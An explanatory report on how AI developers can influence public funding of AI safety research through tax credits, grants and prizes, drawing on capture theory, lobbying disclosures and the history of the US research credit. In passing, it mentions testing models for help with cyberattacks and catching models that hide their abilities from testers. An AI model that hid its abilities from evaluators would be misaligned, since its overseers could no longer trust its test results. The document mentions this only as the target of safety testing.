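# Industry influence over research tax credits, grants and prizes for AI safety

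## Three ways to pay for safety research, and how industry can influence each

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, rather than more capable. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments can also pay for it, using three instruments they have long used for other research. A research tax credit lowers a company's tax bill in proportion to what it spends on research that meets a legal definition. A grant pays a chosen recipient to carry out a project. A prize pays whoever passes a published test first or best.

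AI developers have a stake in tax credits, grants and prizes for safety research. They employ many of the researchers, own the models that outside researchers need to study, and could receive some of the money. Publicly funded testing may also reveal faults in their products. How far they can shape each instrument to suit their own interests depends a good deal on how it works. No tax credit specifically for AI safety research appears to be in force as of December 2026, so the evidence on credits comes from analogies, mainly with the general US research credit.

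### Ten million dollars by three routes

Suppose a government wants to put $10 million into safety testing, which means trying to make AI models misbehave before public release and measuring how often they do.

With a tax credit, the government helps pay for research by reducing a company's tax bill dollar for dollar. A company that owes $50 million in tax and has a $10 million credit pays $40 million. (A $10 million deduction would save it only $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21%, because a deduction reduces taxable profit rather than the tax itself.) The credit is a percentage of the company's qualifying spending. At 25%, the rate in one proposal for an AI safety credit, a company would earn a $10 million credit by spending $40 million on qualifying tests, and it would choose those tests itself.

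A statute or regulation defines which spending earns the tax credit, and outside interests can influence the result at three stages. Legislators write the eligibility definition into a statute, along with the rate and any cap. Tax officials then add detail by regulation, often with examples of what does and does not count. Years later, an auditor may review a company's claim and decide whether a particular engineer's week of work was research.

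Suppose the same companies also spend $60 million a year on routine checks that their products work. If one sentence in the regulation lets those checks count, qualifying spending rises from $40 million to $100 million and the public cost rises from $10 million to $25 million, even though the companies have done no extra testing. This is called relabelling, which means describing work that would have happened anyway as safety research to qualify for support. Many credits pay only for spending above a baseline, which limits the loss but still leaves companies an incentive to relabel. The public cost has no upper limit unless the statute sets one.

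With a grant, officials decide what to fund before they pay. For example, a legislature might appropriate $10 million to an agency, which announces what kinds of testing it wants, has reviewers score the proposals, and funds 20 projects at $500,000 each. The cost stays at $10 million however many people apply. Industry can try to influence the appropriation, the agency's priorities and the selection of recipients. Influence over priorities is easy to overlook, but it can change what work gets funded even when the budget and reviewers stay the same. An agency could ask for better methods of testing models or for independent checks of developers' published safety claims, and developers would have good reason to prefer the first. Agencies often ask advisory panels of outside experts for help with priorities or applications, and developers' staff are obvious candidates to join them. Companies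 may also contribute money to the grants, as they do in the UK's Alignment Project.

Legislators can bypass the competition with an earmark, which is money they direct to a named recipient or project. If they earmark $2 million of the $10 million for one university's testing laboratory, the agency can fund 16 competitive projects instead of 20. To get that money, the university's lobbyists need to persuade legislators rather than the agency.

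A prize pays for a result. A government might offer $6 million, $3 million and $1 million for the three tools that find the most hidden faults in a set of AI models. If 30 teams each spend $1 million, $10 million of public money prompts $30 million of work, and the 27 losing teams bear their own costs. If no tool reaches a minimum score, the government can keep its money. The prize criteria (the published test and scoring rules) matter as much here as the eligibility definition does for a tax credit. Industry can influence how the criteria are written, how judges apply them, and how contestants get the equipment or data they need.

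Who supplies the models for testing matters more in AI than in most fields, because the models most worth testing belong to a few companies. A developer that lends a prize's organisers models with known faults planted in them largely determines, even if unintentionally, which faults the winning tool will be good at finding. Grants have the same weakness, since a university team with $500,000 to test a frontier model may still need the developer's permission to look inside it.

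Leverage is a developer's ability to change what safety work the public pays for, who gets paid, or what counts as success. Developers can gain it by lobbying, but their control over the models would give them leverage even if none of them employed a lobbyist.

### Lobbying and capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a public decision by contacting the officials or legislators who make it. Capture is an outcome in which an industry, by its own action, repeatedly or lastingly steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Lobbying does not always result in capture, because a company can lobby and lose, or lobby for something that is good for everyone.

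The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treated regulation as something industries acquire. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself: give it public money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. In return, an industry can offer politicians the votes and resources they need. The gains from a favourable rule go to a few firms, which each have a reason to organise, while the losses are spread across many voters, who each lose too little to bother finding out. Stigler concluded that regulation, as a rule, mainly serves the regulated industry. As part of his evidence, he showed that American states in the early 1930s tended to set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had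 less to fear from road competition.

Stigler added that an industry with the choice will usually prefer a barrier against newcomers to a cash subsidy, because cash attracts new firms that then share it. By that reasoning, established developers should care less about the size of a safety subsidy than about whether its terms fit companies like them.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture too easily, sometimes on little more evidence than that an industry liked a policy. It says that anyone alleging capture should first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where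 the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves it worth having.

The test was written for regulation, and applying it to research money stretches it a little, though not unreasonably. In the example of the $60 million of routine checks, showing capture would require evidence that developers wanted the checks to count, that they asked for this, that the final wording plausibly resulted from their request, and that the public got less safety for its money. A letter from a developer to the tax authority would prove the lobbying but not the other points.

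*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on the legal response to new technology, cites a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This definition covers subsidies as plainly as rules, but it also includes nearly all successful lobbying, even lobbying that improves a policy.

Lobbying can improve a policy because officials often lack information that companies have. Someone drafting a definition of safety testing needs to know what such tests involve, what they cost and which of them a company would run anyway, and the people who know these things mostly work for developers. Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Axios for *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof" and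 that people in Congress wanted ideas. He has an interest in saying so, but the need is real. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that the dominant companies supplying the expertise have a stake in the outcome. The resulting policy can favor them even if nobody behaves corruptly.

Older research gives some idea of how far US rule-making leans towards business. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final text of more than 30 federal rules, and found that business commenters influenced the content while other commenters did not. This could be because industry had captured the agencies, or because businesses sent better information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) described a third possibility, that interested parties can send an agency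 so much technical material that other groups give up trying to follow the argument.

Stigler's theory also fits awkwardly with the recent history of technology companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture, but it observes that these companies have seldom lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors. More often, the large ones have turned existing rules to their advantage. A research credit already in the tax code is a rule they could use in this way.

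People in AI politics also accuse each other of "regulatory capture." In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, used the phrase against the plan, arguing that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller model-makers cannot (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). His argument is about who would gain, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence of intent and of harm to the public.

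### The evidence on AI developers

The most systematic account of how AI companies influence US policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews with experts about what capture would look like in AI policy and how companies might bring it about. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, the category nearest to ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviews mentioned academic capture, in which industry shapes what researchers study or conclude, and nine mentioned information management, or control over what policymakers know. Influence through status, where officials defer to people they admire, and influence over the media each came up in seven. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation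 that puts too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

These numbers reflect expert opinion, not measured effects, and a channel that 15 people name may just be the easiest one to notice. The interviews were also about regulating general-purpose AI, not funding research. Academic capture is the channel that applies most directly to research funding, and one of the remedies Wei and colleagues recommend is independent funding for the AI research and policy community. Public money for safety research could provide that, but only if developers can't steer it.

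Newer work is broader but does not settle the question of effects. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles from around large international AI events and identified 249 instances of what they classed as capture mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over public narratives and the evasion or contentious interpretation of laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. Companies and governments most often justified these by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the work, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, describes corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to act in the interest of corporations, a less demanding definition than Carpenter and Moss's. News coverage of summits will also pick up speeches and slogans, but it is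 unlikely to reveal a changed clause in a tax regulation, which is the kind of change a tax credit gives companies reason to seek.

Lobbying spending is easier to count because US law requires regular disclosure. The table uses two analyses of these disclosures by Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on money in politics: *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, for 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

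| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

The two specialist AI companies' lobbying spending is still small by the conglomerates' standards, but it is growing fast. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, counted about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia combined in the same quarter, 61% more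 than a year earlier.

Lobbying totals for the same company differ between sources. Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company. POGO's growth figures imply that the three companies it covers spent about $6.1 million that quarter, but Issue One's numbers for them add up to $4.4 million. The most likely reason is that some counts include subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms that others leave out, so following a trend within one source is safer than comparing figures from two.

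None of this separates lobbying over safety research from other lobbying. Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other things. Anthropic's disclosed topics in the second quarter included AI safety standards and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, which at least shows a developer taking an interest in a public research budget. Such filings list the topics and the company's total lobbying spending, but not the amount spent on each topic or the wording the lobbyists asked for.

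Lobbying totals also leave out campaign money, which is far larger. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $6 million of federal lobbying in 2025. The Campaign Legal Center advocates limits on such spending, and its total combines companies and investors with different aims. Still, a legislator deciding on the definition in a tax credit may well have the donations in mind as well as the lobbyist's memo.

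### Four questions for any scheme

This section compares the schemes themselves, using four questions, because spending totals cannot show which scheme gives developers the most leverage.

Tax credits, grants and prizes differ in who writes the rules and how long the wording lasts. A definition in a tax statute stays in force until it expires or legislators change it, so a company that wins a favourable phrase may profit from it for decades. A call for grant proposals usually governs one round of funding, and prize criteria govern one contest. Lobbying over a tax definition can therefore be worth far more to a company than the same effort spent on a single competition.

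Industry influence also depends on who applies the rules. Companies first decide for themselves what to claim under a tax credit, and auditors examine only some of the claims. Reviewers and agency staff select grants, and judges or an automatic scoring system decide prizes. In each case, it matters whether the person deciding works for an AI developer, used to work for one, or depends on one for information.

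The public can also see only part of how each scheme's rules are shaped. In the United States, people can normally read comments on a draft tax regulation, but the law keeps a company's tax return and most of its exchanges with an auditor confidential. Grant agencies usually publish their awards but keep reviewers' discussions private. Prize organisers publish their criteria but seldom their earlier conversations with sponsors. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of intent and action, so a scheme in which both are hidden can appear free of undue influence merely because nobody can check.

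The last difference is who receives the money. A profitable developer can claim a tax credit directly. A university or charity that pays no income tax gets nothing from a credit unless the law makes it payable in cash, and a company running at a loss usually has to carry its credit forward to a profitable year. Grants and prizes can go to outsiders, but a developer may still benefit without receiving any of the money. For example, if public money pays a university team to find and fix a weakness in a developer's model, the developer saves the cost of doing that work itself.

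## The fight over what counts as research in the US tax credit

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit for "qualified research", and for more than 40 years companies and the government have argued over what that phrase covers. Anyone designing a credit for AI safety research would have to write a similar definition. The companies involved were mostly manufacturers and other established businesses, not AI developers, but the dispute left a long public record of what companies asked for and what they got.

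### From fast food to "technological" research

Congress created the credit in 1981 and set it at 25% of research spending above a baseline. According to Guenther's history for the Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022), legislators borrowed their definition of research from Section 174, an older provision that let companies deduct research costs immediately. In practice, that definition covered nearly all the costs of developing or improving a product. Congress excluded only research done abroad, research in the social sciences or humanities, and research that someone else had paid for.

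At hearings in 1984, members of Congress and Treasury officials complained that fast-food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists were claiming the credit. They also worried about credits for inventing a Chicken McNugget or a banana that tasted like an orange, according to Shanahan's *Research tax credit regulations*, a tax practitioner's attack on the later rules. The Treasury, which writes tax regulations with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asked Congress to limit the credit to research aimed at "a significant technological improvement".

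Congress narrowed the definition in 1986 but did not adopt that phrase. A company now had to meet four conditions. First, its spending still had to count as research under Section 174. Second, it had to do the research "for the purpose of discovering information which is technological in nature" and useful for a new or improved business component, meaning a product, process, piece of software or similar item that it sold or used. Third, substantially all of the work had to be part of a process of experimentation. Fourth, the work had to aim for better function, performance, reliability or quality, not style or taste. Congress also excluded software that a company wrote mainly for its own use, except where regulations allowed it, and cut the credit's rate to 20%.

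Congress had not specified whether "discovering information" included learning something new to a company's own engineers but familiar to everyone else in the field, and a lot of money depended on the answer.

### The 1998 proposal and Congress's reply

The IRS took 12 years to propose a definition of research, in a draft regulation titled *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (1998). The draft would have limited the credit to research seeking knowledge beyond what skilled professionals in the field commonly knew. After consulting the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the IRS also proposed requiring companies to follow four steps: form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, run the experiment and record the results, then refine or discard the hypothesis. The IRS saw no extra burden in the record-keeping because it assumed that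 anyone doing genuine experiments already wrote down the results. It suggested that software developers might do so in code comments.

Guenther reports that most of the businesses and tax advisers who commented wanted the common-knowledge standard scrapped. They called it subjective and contrary to Congress's intent. Commenters also objected that the four steps described pure science, not the way companies develop products.

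The Tax Executives Institute, an association of corporate tax managers, made submissions throughout the dispute. Staff from Northern Telecom, Westinghouse and Thiokol helped to prepare its *Proposed regulations under section 41 on the eligibility of internal-use software* (1997), which commented on an earlier draft of the rules on software for companies' own use.

Advisers to smaller firms objected too. Miller (2000), in *Attorney Urges Treasury Not to Adopt Proposed Research Credit Regs*, applied the draft to her consulting clients, which had annual receipts of $5 million to $50 million, and concluded that none would still qualify. She wrote that the IRS examiners she dealt with already expected Nobel Prize-level science. Some had decided that a technology was known because they had read about something similar in a trade magazine. Miller earned her living from claims for the credit, but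 her complaint was specific about what happens when a tax examiner has to judge the state of an unfamiliar field.

Congress took up the dispute when it extended the credit in 1999. In the conference report, which explains the bill's final text, negotiators from the two chambers urged the Treasury to consider the comments carefully, particularly those on common knowledge. They described qualifying information as new to the taxpayer and "not freely available to the general public". They accepted research that used existing technology or relied on established principles, so long as its purpose was to discover information. They also warned against unreasonable record-keeping and told the Treasury not to treat software as internal merely because it supported a service. A conference report does not have the force of a statute, and this one did not order the Treasury to drop the common-knowledge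 standard. The published rule-making documents do not show who had raised the matter with the negotiators.

### The rule that lasted 28 days

On 3 January 2001 the Treasury Department (2001) published its final regulation, Treasury Decision 8930, which kept a requirement known as the discovery test. Research qualified only if a company did it to gain knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in a field of science or engineering.

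Commenters had argued that a company met the discovery requirement if it resolved its own uncertainty. The Treasury replied that Congress had narrowed the definition of research in 1986 because companies were claiming the credit for almost any product development, and it cited three court decisions that had applied a discovery requirement. It also cited a 1998 conference report that had allowed credits for results that other people had already achieved but were not yet common knowledge. The Treasury reasoned that Congress would not have needed to say this unless results that were common knowledge were ineligible.

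The Treasury conceded other points. It defined common knowledge as what skilled professionals should know after a reasonable investigation, and confirmed that a rival's trade secrets did not normally count. A patent would be conclusive proof of discovery. The four steps became optional, and companies no longer had to record their results. Instead, they had to write down at the start of a project what they hoped to learn and how it went beyond common knowledge. The Treasury estimated that this would take the average company an hour and a half a year.

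These concessions did not satisfy the critics, who disliked the test itself and complained that they had never had a chance to comment on some provisions of the final rule. Packard notes in *Postponed research credit regulations and discovery test* that many thought the Treasury should have issued the new text as another proposal. Shanahan feared that IRS agents would use the test to challenge ordinary product development.

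The Clinton administration issued the rule in its last weeks. On 31 January, 11 days after George W. Bush took office, the government announced a review of the rule in the IRS's *Comments on Research Credit Regulations* (2001). It postponed the rule's effective date, promised to reconsider all earlier comments and invited new ones. Companies could still rely on the rule in the meantime.

At least one commenter wanted to keep the discovery test. In *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs*, Wamsley (2001), a recent University of Virginia law graduate who had published a study of the definition, argued that research which adds to existing knowledge is more likely to benefit other firms, and that companies are less likely to do it without a subsidy because the outcome is uncertain. He concluded that a narrow definition would produce more research per dollar. He also wanted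 a stricter test for software that companies develop for their own use, since they would write most of it anyway and seldom share it. He welcomed the end of the compulsory four steps and of the requirement to record every result, but he thought the lighter documentation rule of January 2001 was a reasonable compromise.

### Dropping the test, and tightening what remained

The government proposed to abolish the discovery test in December 2001. The Treasury Department's press release, *Treasury Issues Research Credit Regulations*, described the test as a requirement "not found in the statute" and the greatest single source of controversy between taxpayers and the IRS. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill said that removing it would make it easier for businesses developing new products to qualify for the credit.

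The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2001), the December draft, argued that Congress had wanted to separate technological research from work on things like advertising and financial products, and had not meant to require a scientific discovery. In its January rule, the Treasury had relied on a footnote in the 1986 conference report about research intended to "expand or refine existing principles of computer science". It now treated the footnote as only one clear example of technological research. The same IRS lawyer was the contact for the 1998 draft, the January rule and the December draft, which suggests that the change of view came from the new political leadership rather than new staff.

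The draft also replaced the requirement to document each project at the start with a limit on experimentation, which would exclude work whose method and design were "readily discernible and applicable" from the beginning.

The Tax Executives Institute's *Comments on proposed regulations relating to the credit for increasing research activities* (2002) called the draft a "laudable and bold change in course". Staff from Ford, Kimberly-Clark and Georgia-Pacific played leading roles in preparing the comments. The institute still asked for wider protection for patented work, looser rules on research after commercial production begins, and a narrower measure of company receipts, which affects the credit's baseline. Other commenters objected that the "readily discernible" limit was effectively the discovery test under another name. One commenter warned instead that the draft seemed to let companies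 claim all their design costs, because the right design is never certain when designers start work.

The final rule, Treasury Decision 9104, appeared in the Federal Register (2004) on 2 January 2004. Research qualifies under the rule if a company intends to eliminate uncertainty about developing or improving a business component. Uncertainty exists if "the information available to the taxpayer" does not establish whether or how the company can do this, or what the appropriate design is. The rule explicitly does not require the company to seek anything beyond common knowledge.

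The Treasury removed the "readily discernible" limit, as commenters had asked, but tightened the definition of experimentation. A company must identify the uncertainty, identify at least one alternative that might resolve it, and evaluate the alternatives through a process that relies on the natural sciences, engineering or computer science. A company that starts out uncertain and ends up with a working product must still prove that it experimented along the way. The Treasury also refused to widen the patent protection or narrow the measure of receipts.

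Another clarification helped claimants by allowing some research activities that aren't experimentation to count. At least 80% of the research activities on a component must be experimentation, which is the threshold for "substantially all", and the rest must meet the Section 174 test and not fall under an exclusion.

### One testing tool under three tests

Suppose a frontier developer spends $4 million on an automated tool that tests its models for dangerous behaviour. The tool writes thousands of requests for help with cyberattacks, sends them to a model, and uses a second model to grade the answers. Every technique comes from published papers. The engineers know the general method and that they can build the tool, but not which combination of request-writing and grading methods will catch the most dangerous answers without too many false alarms. They build three versions, compare each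 version's grades with human experts' grades, and keep the best.

Under the January 2001 rule, the developer would probably get nothing, because a skilled professional who searched the literature would know how to build the tool. In one of the Treasury's own examples, a manufacturer was unsure how to use an unfamiliar material, but its work did not qualify because others in the field should have known. A company could still use existing technology to find out something new, so the developer might have qualified if it had been looking for an unknown way to catch models hiding their abilities from testers. The ordinary tool also had a second problem, because the rule did not count choosing the best design as experimentation if the company already knew that it could build the thing and how.

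The same work would probably qualify under the 2004 rule. This developer did not know which design was appropriate and used computer science to compare three alternatives systematically. If it spent $3.4 million, or 85%, on that process and the other $600,000 on related research, the whole $4 million could count. The most widely available version of the credit now pays 14% of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. A developer already above that baseline could earn a credit of up to $560,000 on the $4 million. A developer that only installed a published tool and checked that it worked would have no process of experimentation to show.

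The stricter test for internal-use software could again change whether the work qualifies. Congress expected such software to be innovative, to involve significant economic risk and to be unavailable commercially. The January 2001 rule measured innovation and technical risk against the common knowledge of skilled professionals, and the December draft called for software that differed "in a significant and inventive way" from what came before. A tool assembled from published methods would be unlikely to meet either standard, and it would fail anyway if the developer could have bought an equivalent.

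Whether the tool has to meet that test depends on how the developer uses it. Software built for use in other qualified research is exempt, which could cover a tool that helps engineers develop a new model. A tool built mainly to sell could also be exempt. Under the 2001 versions of the rules, a tool for monitoring finished models inside the company would have been more likely to face the test. The Treasury left the software rules out of the 2004 decision and finished them only in 2016, when it limited the internal-use category mainly to software for general and administrative functions such as finance and personnel. Most safety-testing tools would probably now fall outside that category, though one built mainly to produce reports for regulators might not.

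Running the finished tool on each new model is separate from building the tool. The law excludes routine quality-control testing, so the developer would have a reason to describe those runs as part of the model's development. Suppose the developer repeats the $60 million of routine checks from the earlier example every year and succeeds in relabelling them. It must treat past years the same way, which raises its baseline by $30 million. The other $30 million earns the 14% credit, worth $4.2 million a year for no additional testing.

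### Capture or correction?

Industry clearly campaigned against the discovery test, and the government removed it. This meets the intent and action parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The timing and O'Neill's statement suggest that the campaign probably influenced the decision, although a new, business-friendly administration might have changed course anyway. The remaining question is whether the change harmed the public.

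There is a reasonable case for calling it a correction. The phrase about exceeding common knowledge is not in the statute. The Treasury asked Congress for a demanding technological standard in the 1980s, did not get the wording it wanted, and then wrote a demanding standard into a regulation. Congress's 1999 report gave companies grounds to object. The three court decisions on the Treasury's side all concerned companies' internal software, for which Congress had deliberately set a higher bar. An unworkable test also harms the public, because companies have less reason to start a project when they can't count on receiving the credit.

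But the Treasury could have fixed the rule without going so far. The 1999 report described information that was new to the taxpayer and not freely available to the public. Treasury Decision 9104 adopted the first condition but did not explicitly include the second. An auditor might argue that anything freely available is "available to the taxpayer", but the rule doesn't require the company to look for it. Wamsley's argument applies directly to this omission, since a company that works out what its competitors already know creates little that anyone else can use.

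Later evidence on the credit's value for money is discouraging but does not show whether the 2004 rule is to blame. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Tax Policy* (2009) that a substantial share of the credit rewarded companies for research they would have done anyway. It mainly blamed the way the baseline worked, not the definition of research. Attributing the waste to the 2004 rule would require knowing how much extra spending the rule made eligible and how much of that spending would not have happened without the credit.

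Industry won a change that went further than was needed to fix the old rule, but the evidence does not establish regulatory capture. The Treasury's refusals are also evidence against the claim that companies simply dictated the text. The imbalance among participants is more worrying. Corporate tax managers and advisers whose clients had money at stake dominated the debate, while the person arguing for a test that would buy the public more research had just left law school. Stigler's theory predicts this imbalance when gains are concentrated and losses are spread widely.

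### From the definition to the form

Despite the 2004 rule, GAO found that the IRS and companies were still fighting in 2009 over internal-use software, the point at which commercial production begins, and the records needed to support a claim. Since then the dispute has moved towards paperwork, which can matter as much as the definition of research. An examiner who cannot see what a company did on each project is unlikely to spot ordinary work relabelled as research.

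The National Association of Manufacturers has opposed the IRS at several stages. It objected to new information requirements for companies seeking refunds in a letter that Tax Notes published as *NAM Charges Stakeholders Had No Say in Research Credit Refund Rules* (2022). The IRS has repeatedly eased the introduction of these requirements. According to EY's *IRS makes Form 6765 Section G optional for 2025 tax year* (2025), companies will have 45 days to complete a deficient refund claim during a transition period that runs to 10 January 2027.

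The larger fight is over Form 6765, which companies use to claim the credit. Manufacturers asked the IRS to drop all of its proposed changes to the form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Manufacturing Industry Slams Proposed R&D Tax Credit Form Tweaks* (2023). The IRS went ahead with a revised form in 2024. Section G of the revised form requires companies to break down their research by business component, so the developer in the example might have to list its testing tool separately from its models.

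In *Research Credit Reform for Manufacturers Needed Now*, Wallace (2026) writes that the new demands cover 658 pieces of information. Wallace, an accountant who advises manufacturers, sides with them but also reports the IRS's explanation that manufacturers had taken advantage of the credit and supported their claims poorly. He traces the IRS's tougher approach to the Union Carbide case, which concerned research done during production and ended in 2012. Manufacturers consider the decision outdated, partly because it relied on a doctrine that courts should defer to agencies, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2024.

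In October 2025 the IRS (2025) made Section G optional for that tax year and extended the comment period on its instructions to 31 March 2026. Two weeks before the deadline, IRS adviser David Hudson told a Tax Executives Institute event that the requirement was "still being evaluated" and might change again. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Mulling Tweak to Panned R&D Tax Credit Form Requirement* (2026) reported his remarks and companies' complaint that they would have to track spending across hundreds or even thousands of components.

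On 30 March, the National Association of Manufacturers (2026) wrote to the Treasury, with co-signers including the American Chemistry Council and the American Bakers Association. *MSCI, Allies Urge U.S. Treasury Department To Reform Practices* (2026), a summary by the Metals Service Center Institute, another signatory, says the central complaint is that reporting requirements go far beyond the records businesses ordinarily keep. Companies made much the same objection in 1999. In the text carried by Packaging World, the manufacturers also argue that the credit's weaknesses exclude much of the research vital to their competitiveness. They ask the Treasury to reassess its audit procedures and develop a reporting framework directly with taxpayers.

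The lobby against mandatory reporting by business component had won delays but not abolition by November 2026, even though it was well organised and the administration had backed the return of immediate research deductions. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, told accountants to prepare for the requirement on returns for the 2026 tax year.

### What tax secrecy hides

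Companies' comments on a regulation are public, but their tax returns are confidential, so the public cannot see what they later claim, for which projects, or why an auditor accepted it. For example, tax staff from Ford and Kimberly-Clark worked on the 2002 comments, but the public cannot tell how much the change was worth to either company.

Even GAO, which had access to IRS data, published only totals. It found that 549 corporations with receipts of at least $1 billion claimed more than half of the $6 billion in net credits for 2005. Large corporations therefore gained most from the credit, although appeals for it were made on behalf of small firms. The totals do not connect any company's lobbying to its claims. A listed company's accounts may show its total research credits without identifying the work behind them. Details usually become public only when a company goes to court, which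 is why Union Carbide and Norwest, a bank, recur in the debate.

Confidentiality has a sound purpose, since competitors could learn a company's plans from a list of its research projects. It also covers agreements that the IRS may reach with a company before the company files a return, including the recordkeeping agreements the agency offered in 2001 when it dropped the special documentation rule. Section G would give IRS examiners more information about claims but would not disclose it to anyone else. If an AI developer claimed the credit for safety testing, or described routine checks as research, outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

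## The campaign to restore the research write-off

US companies can also deduct research costs from their taxable profits, an older tax break that has been worth more to them than the credit. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) puts the tax saved through research deductions in 2021 at about $69 billion, compared with $22.4 billion in research credits. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread these deductions over several years. Businesses campaigned to end the delay, this time including two frontier developers, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company).

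### What the delay cost

A company that spends $100 on research and deducts it that year lowers its taxable profit by $100, which cuts its tax bill by $21 at the 21% corporate rate. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, it still saves $21, but most of the savings come later. The deductions fall in six tax years because the first year counts as only half a year.

| Tax year | Saving with immediate write-off | Saving with five-year write-off |
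|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $2.10 |
| 2 to 5 | none | $4.20 a year |
| 6 | none | $2.10 |
| Total | $21.00 | $21.00 |

Cowx and colleagues calculated that a company spending $304 million on research saves $63.8 million with an immediate write-off, while the slower write-off is worth $53.0 million in today's money. On the same assumptions, the delay costs about $3.60 for every $100 of research.

Restoring the immediate write-off mainly lets a company get its $21 tax saving sooner, while a research credit permanently reduces its tax. If the whole $100 earned the 14% credit, the company would permanently save $14.

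The slower schedule raises the first year's tax bill by $18.90 for every $100 of research. If spending stays level, instalments from earlier years build up until the annual deduction returns to $100 in the sixth year. If a company's research budget keeps growing, its annual deduction stays below its spending.

### A tax rise that few people expected to happen

Companies had been able to deduct research costs immediately since 1954. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 ended this for spending from 2022 onwards, requiring companies to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign ones over 15. Congress included the change mainly to offset the cost of the law's tax cuts. Cowx and colleagues quote Bloomberg's editorial board, which thought the change "was never intended to actually happen". Wamhoff and Gardner, who are far less sympathetic to business, also doubt that lawmakers meant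 the rule to last (*How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, 2026).

Congress did not repeal the rule in time. In November 2022, the finance chiefs of 178 large companies, including Ford and Boeing, wrote to Congress to complain that it put the United States at a disadvantage. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, also pressed for a return to the old treatment. In March 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote to the heads of several technology companies about their part in the campaign. She told Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that his company had helped lead a lobbying group called the R&D Coalition.

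The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, created Section 174A of the tax code. This section permanently allows companies to deduct domestic research costs immediately, starting with 2025, but leaves foreign research on the 15-year schedule. Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* explains that companies could also deduct their remaining domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 over one or two years. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that this catch-up would bring forward $67 billion of tax savings in 2026.

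Small firms got more generous relief for past years. Dean Zerbe, a former Senate tax lawyer who works for the tax consultancy Alliant, describes how this happened in Bloomberg Law's *R&D Expensing's Return Proves Small Businesses Have Influence* (2025). He and Rick Lazio, a former congressman, met the chairs of both tax-writing committees and told them about affected businesses in their states and districts. One steel company with $12 million in revenue had seen its federal tax bill rise from $307,000 to nearly $800,000. The final law let firms with revenue of up to $31 million apply the immediate write-off retroactively to the earlier years and claim refunds. Zerbe has a commercial interest in research tax breaks, and he may overstate his role. He recalls that legislators were reluctant to grant backdated relief, especially to large businesses, yet large businesses got the catch-up deduction.

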